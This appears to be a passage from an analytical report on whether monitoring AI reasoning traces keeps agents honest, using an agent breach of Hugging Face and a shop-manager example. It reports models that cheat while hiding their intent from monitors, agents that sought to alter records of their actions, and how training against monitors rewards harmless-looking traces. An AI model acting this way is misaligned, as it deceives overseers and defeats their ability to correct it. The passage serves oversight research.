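Under the penalty, honesty earns more reward than open cheating, but silent cheating earns more than either. Training can therefore remove the evidence of cheating from the trace without stopping the cheating. OpenAI (2025) observed this in its own models, where penalising "bad thoughts" failed to stop most of the misbehaviour and led the models to hide their intent. Peng and colleagues' instruction to keep a known answer out of a trace had a similar effect. A model that needs to write down its plan in order to cheat would do worse by staying silent, but this disadvantage shrinks as the model gets better at working without text.

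Training can put pressure on reasoning traces even when developers don't grade them. A limit on length rewards a model for writing less, and a model may also learn to avoid lines of thought that have tended to end in a low reward. In December 2025 OpenAI reported that two of its large training runs had not noticeably reduced monitorability. But Astra's control over its traces grew during training, even though the company is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on them. So traces may not stay informative even if developers don't grade them.

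Reading full traces may still help. Many of the agents in the Hugging Face incident wanted to alter the record of their actions but didn't seem interested in disguising their reasoning, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read it. METR is not sure why, but suggests one reason could be that OpenAI doesn't train on traces.

Monitoring can become a form of training. If a developer changes the training whenever a monitor raises an alarm, and keeps the version of the model that triggers the fewest alarms, the developer selects for traces that look harmless to the monitor as well as for good behaviour. The shop's manager would do the same on a small scale by choosing among several agents based on how sensible their traces looked.

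### Is automated reading enough?

OpenAI relies heavily on automated readers. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* sets the goal of monitoring every workload in which a model is connected to tools. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. With Astra, OpenAI extended similar monitoring to its customers' use of tools.

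OpenAI's best argument is that this system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, had it been running in July. If so, automated reading could have prevented the attack, while METR's slower reading could only explain it. But OpenAI had already studied this incident, and for its reviews after the attack it used what it had learned to make its monitor better at detecting the kinds of behaviour involved. If the system now in use benefited from the same hindsight, its success on this case is weak evidence of how it would do on a new one.

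An alert also has to reach someone who understands it. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that in late May an internal team saw agents reaching the internet. A security tool raised an alert on 27 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), but the tests continued. OpenAI says the leaders who handled a related problem in early July did not know about the message board or see why it mattered. The new monitoring system didn't produce these warnings, and its rule about pausing might have made a difference. Still, the company had relevant warnings weeks before the attack but lacked people who could put them together.

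Automated readers still seem worth having. They cover far more text than people can, and for gross misconduct by agents with access to tools, a late or mistaken alert is better than none. The shop's manager needs a different kind of check, because OpenAI's monitors look for deception, cheating, data theft and sabotage, and an agent that stores prices for an hour is doing none of these. The agent may never have thought about price changes, and then its trace would contain nothing to flag.

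The manager could ask the monitor a better question, such as whether the change affects what customers pay, and that would probably work well. But the monitor's answer would be a short explanation of one aspect of the agent's work, and the manager would have to decide whether to trust it, as with any critique. The agent, an opponent or a monitor has to select what matters before the manager can judge it.

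Full traces are therefore most useful as a record to search when there is a specific reason to look. If a customer complains about paying yesterday's price, the manager can hire a programmer to search the trace for the word "price" and see whether the agent knew about the delay, though finding nothing would not prove that it didn't know. On the day of the decision, one sentence saying that prices could be an hour out of date would have helped the manager more than the whole trace.
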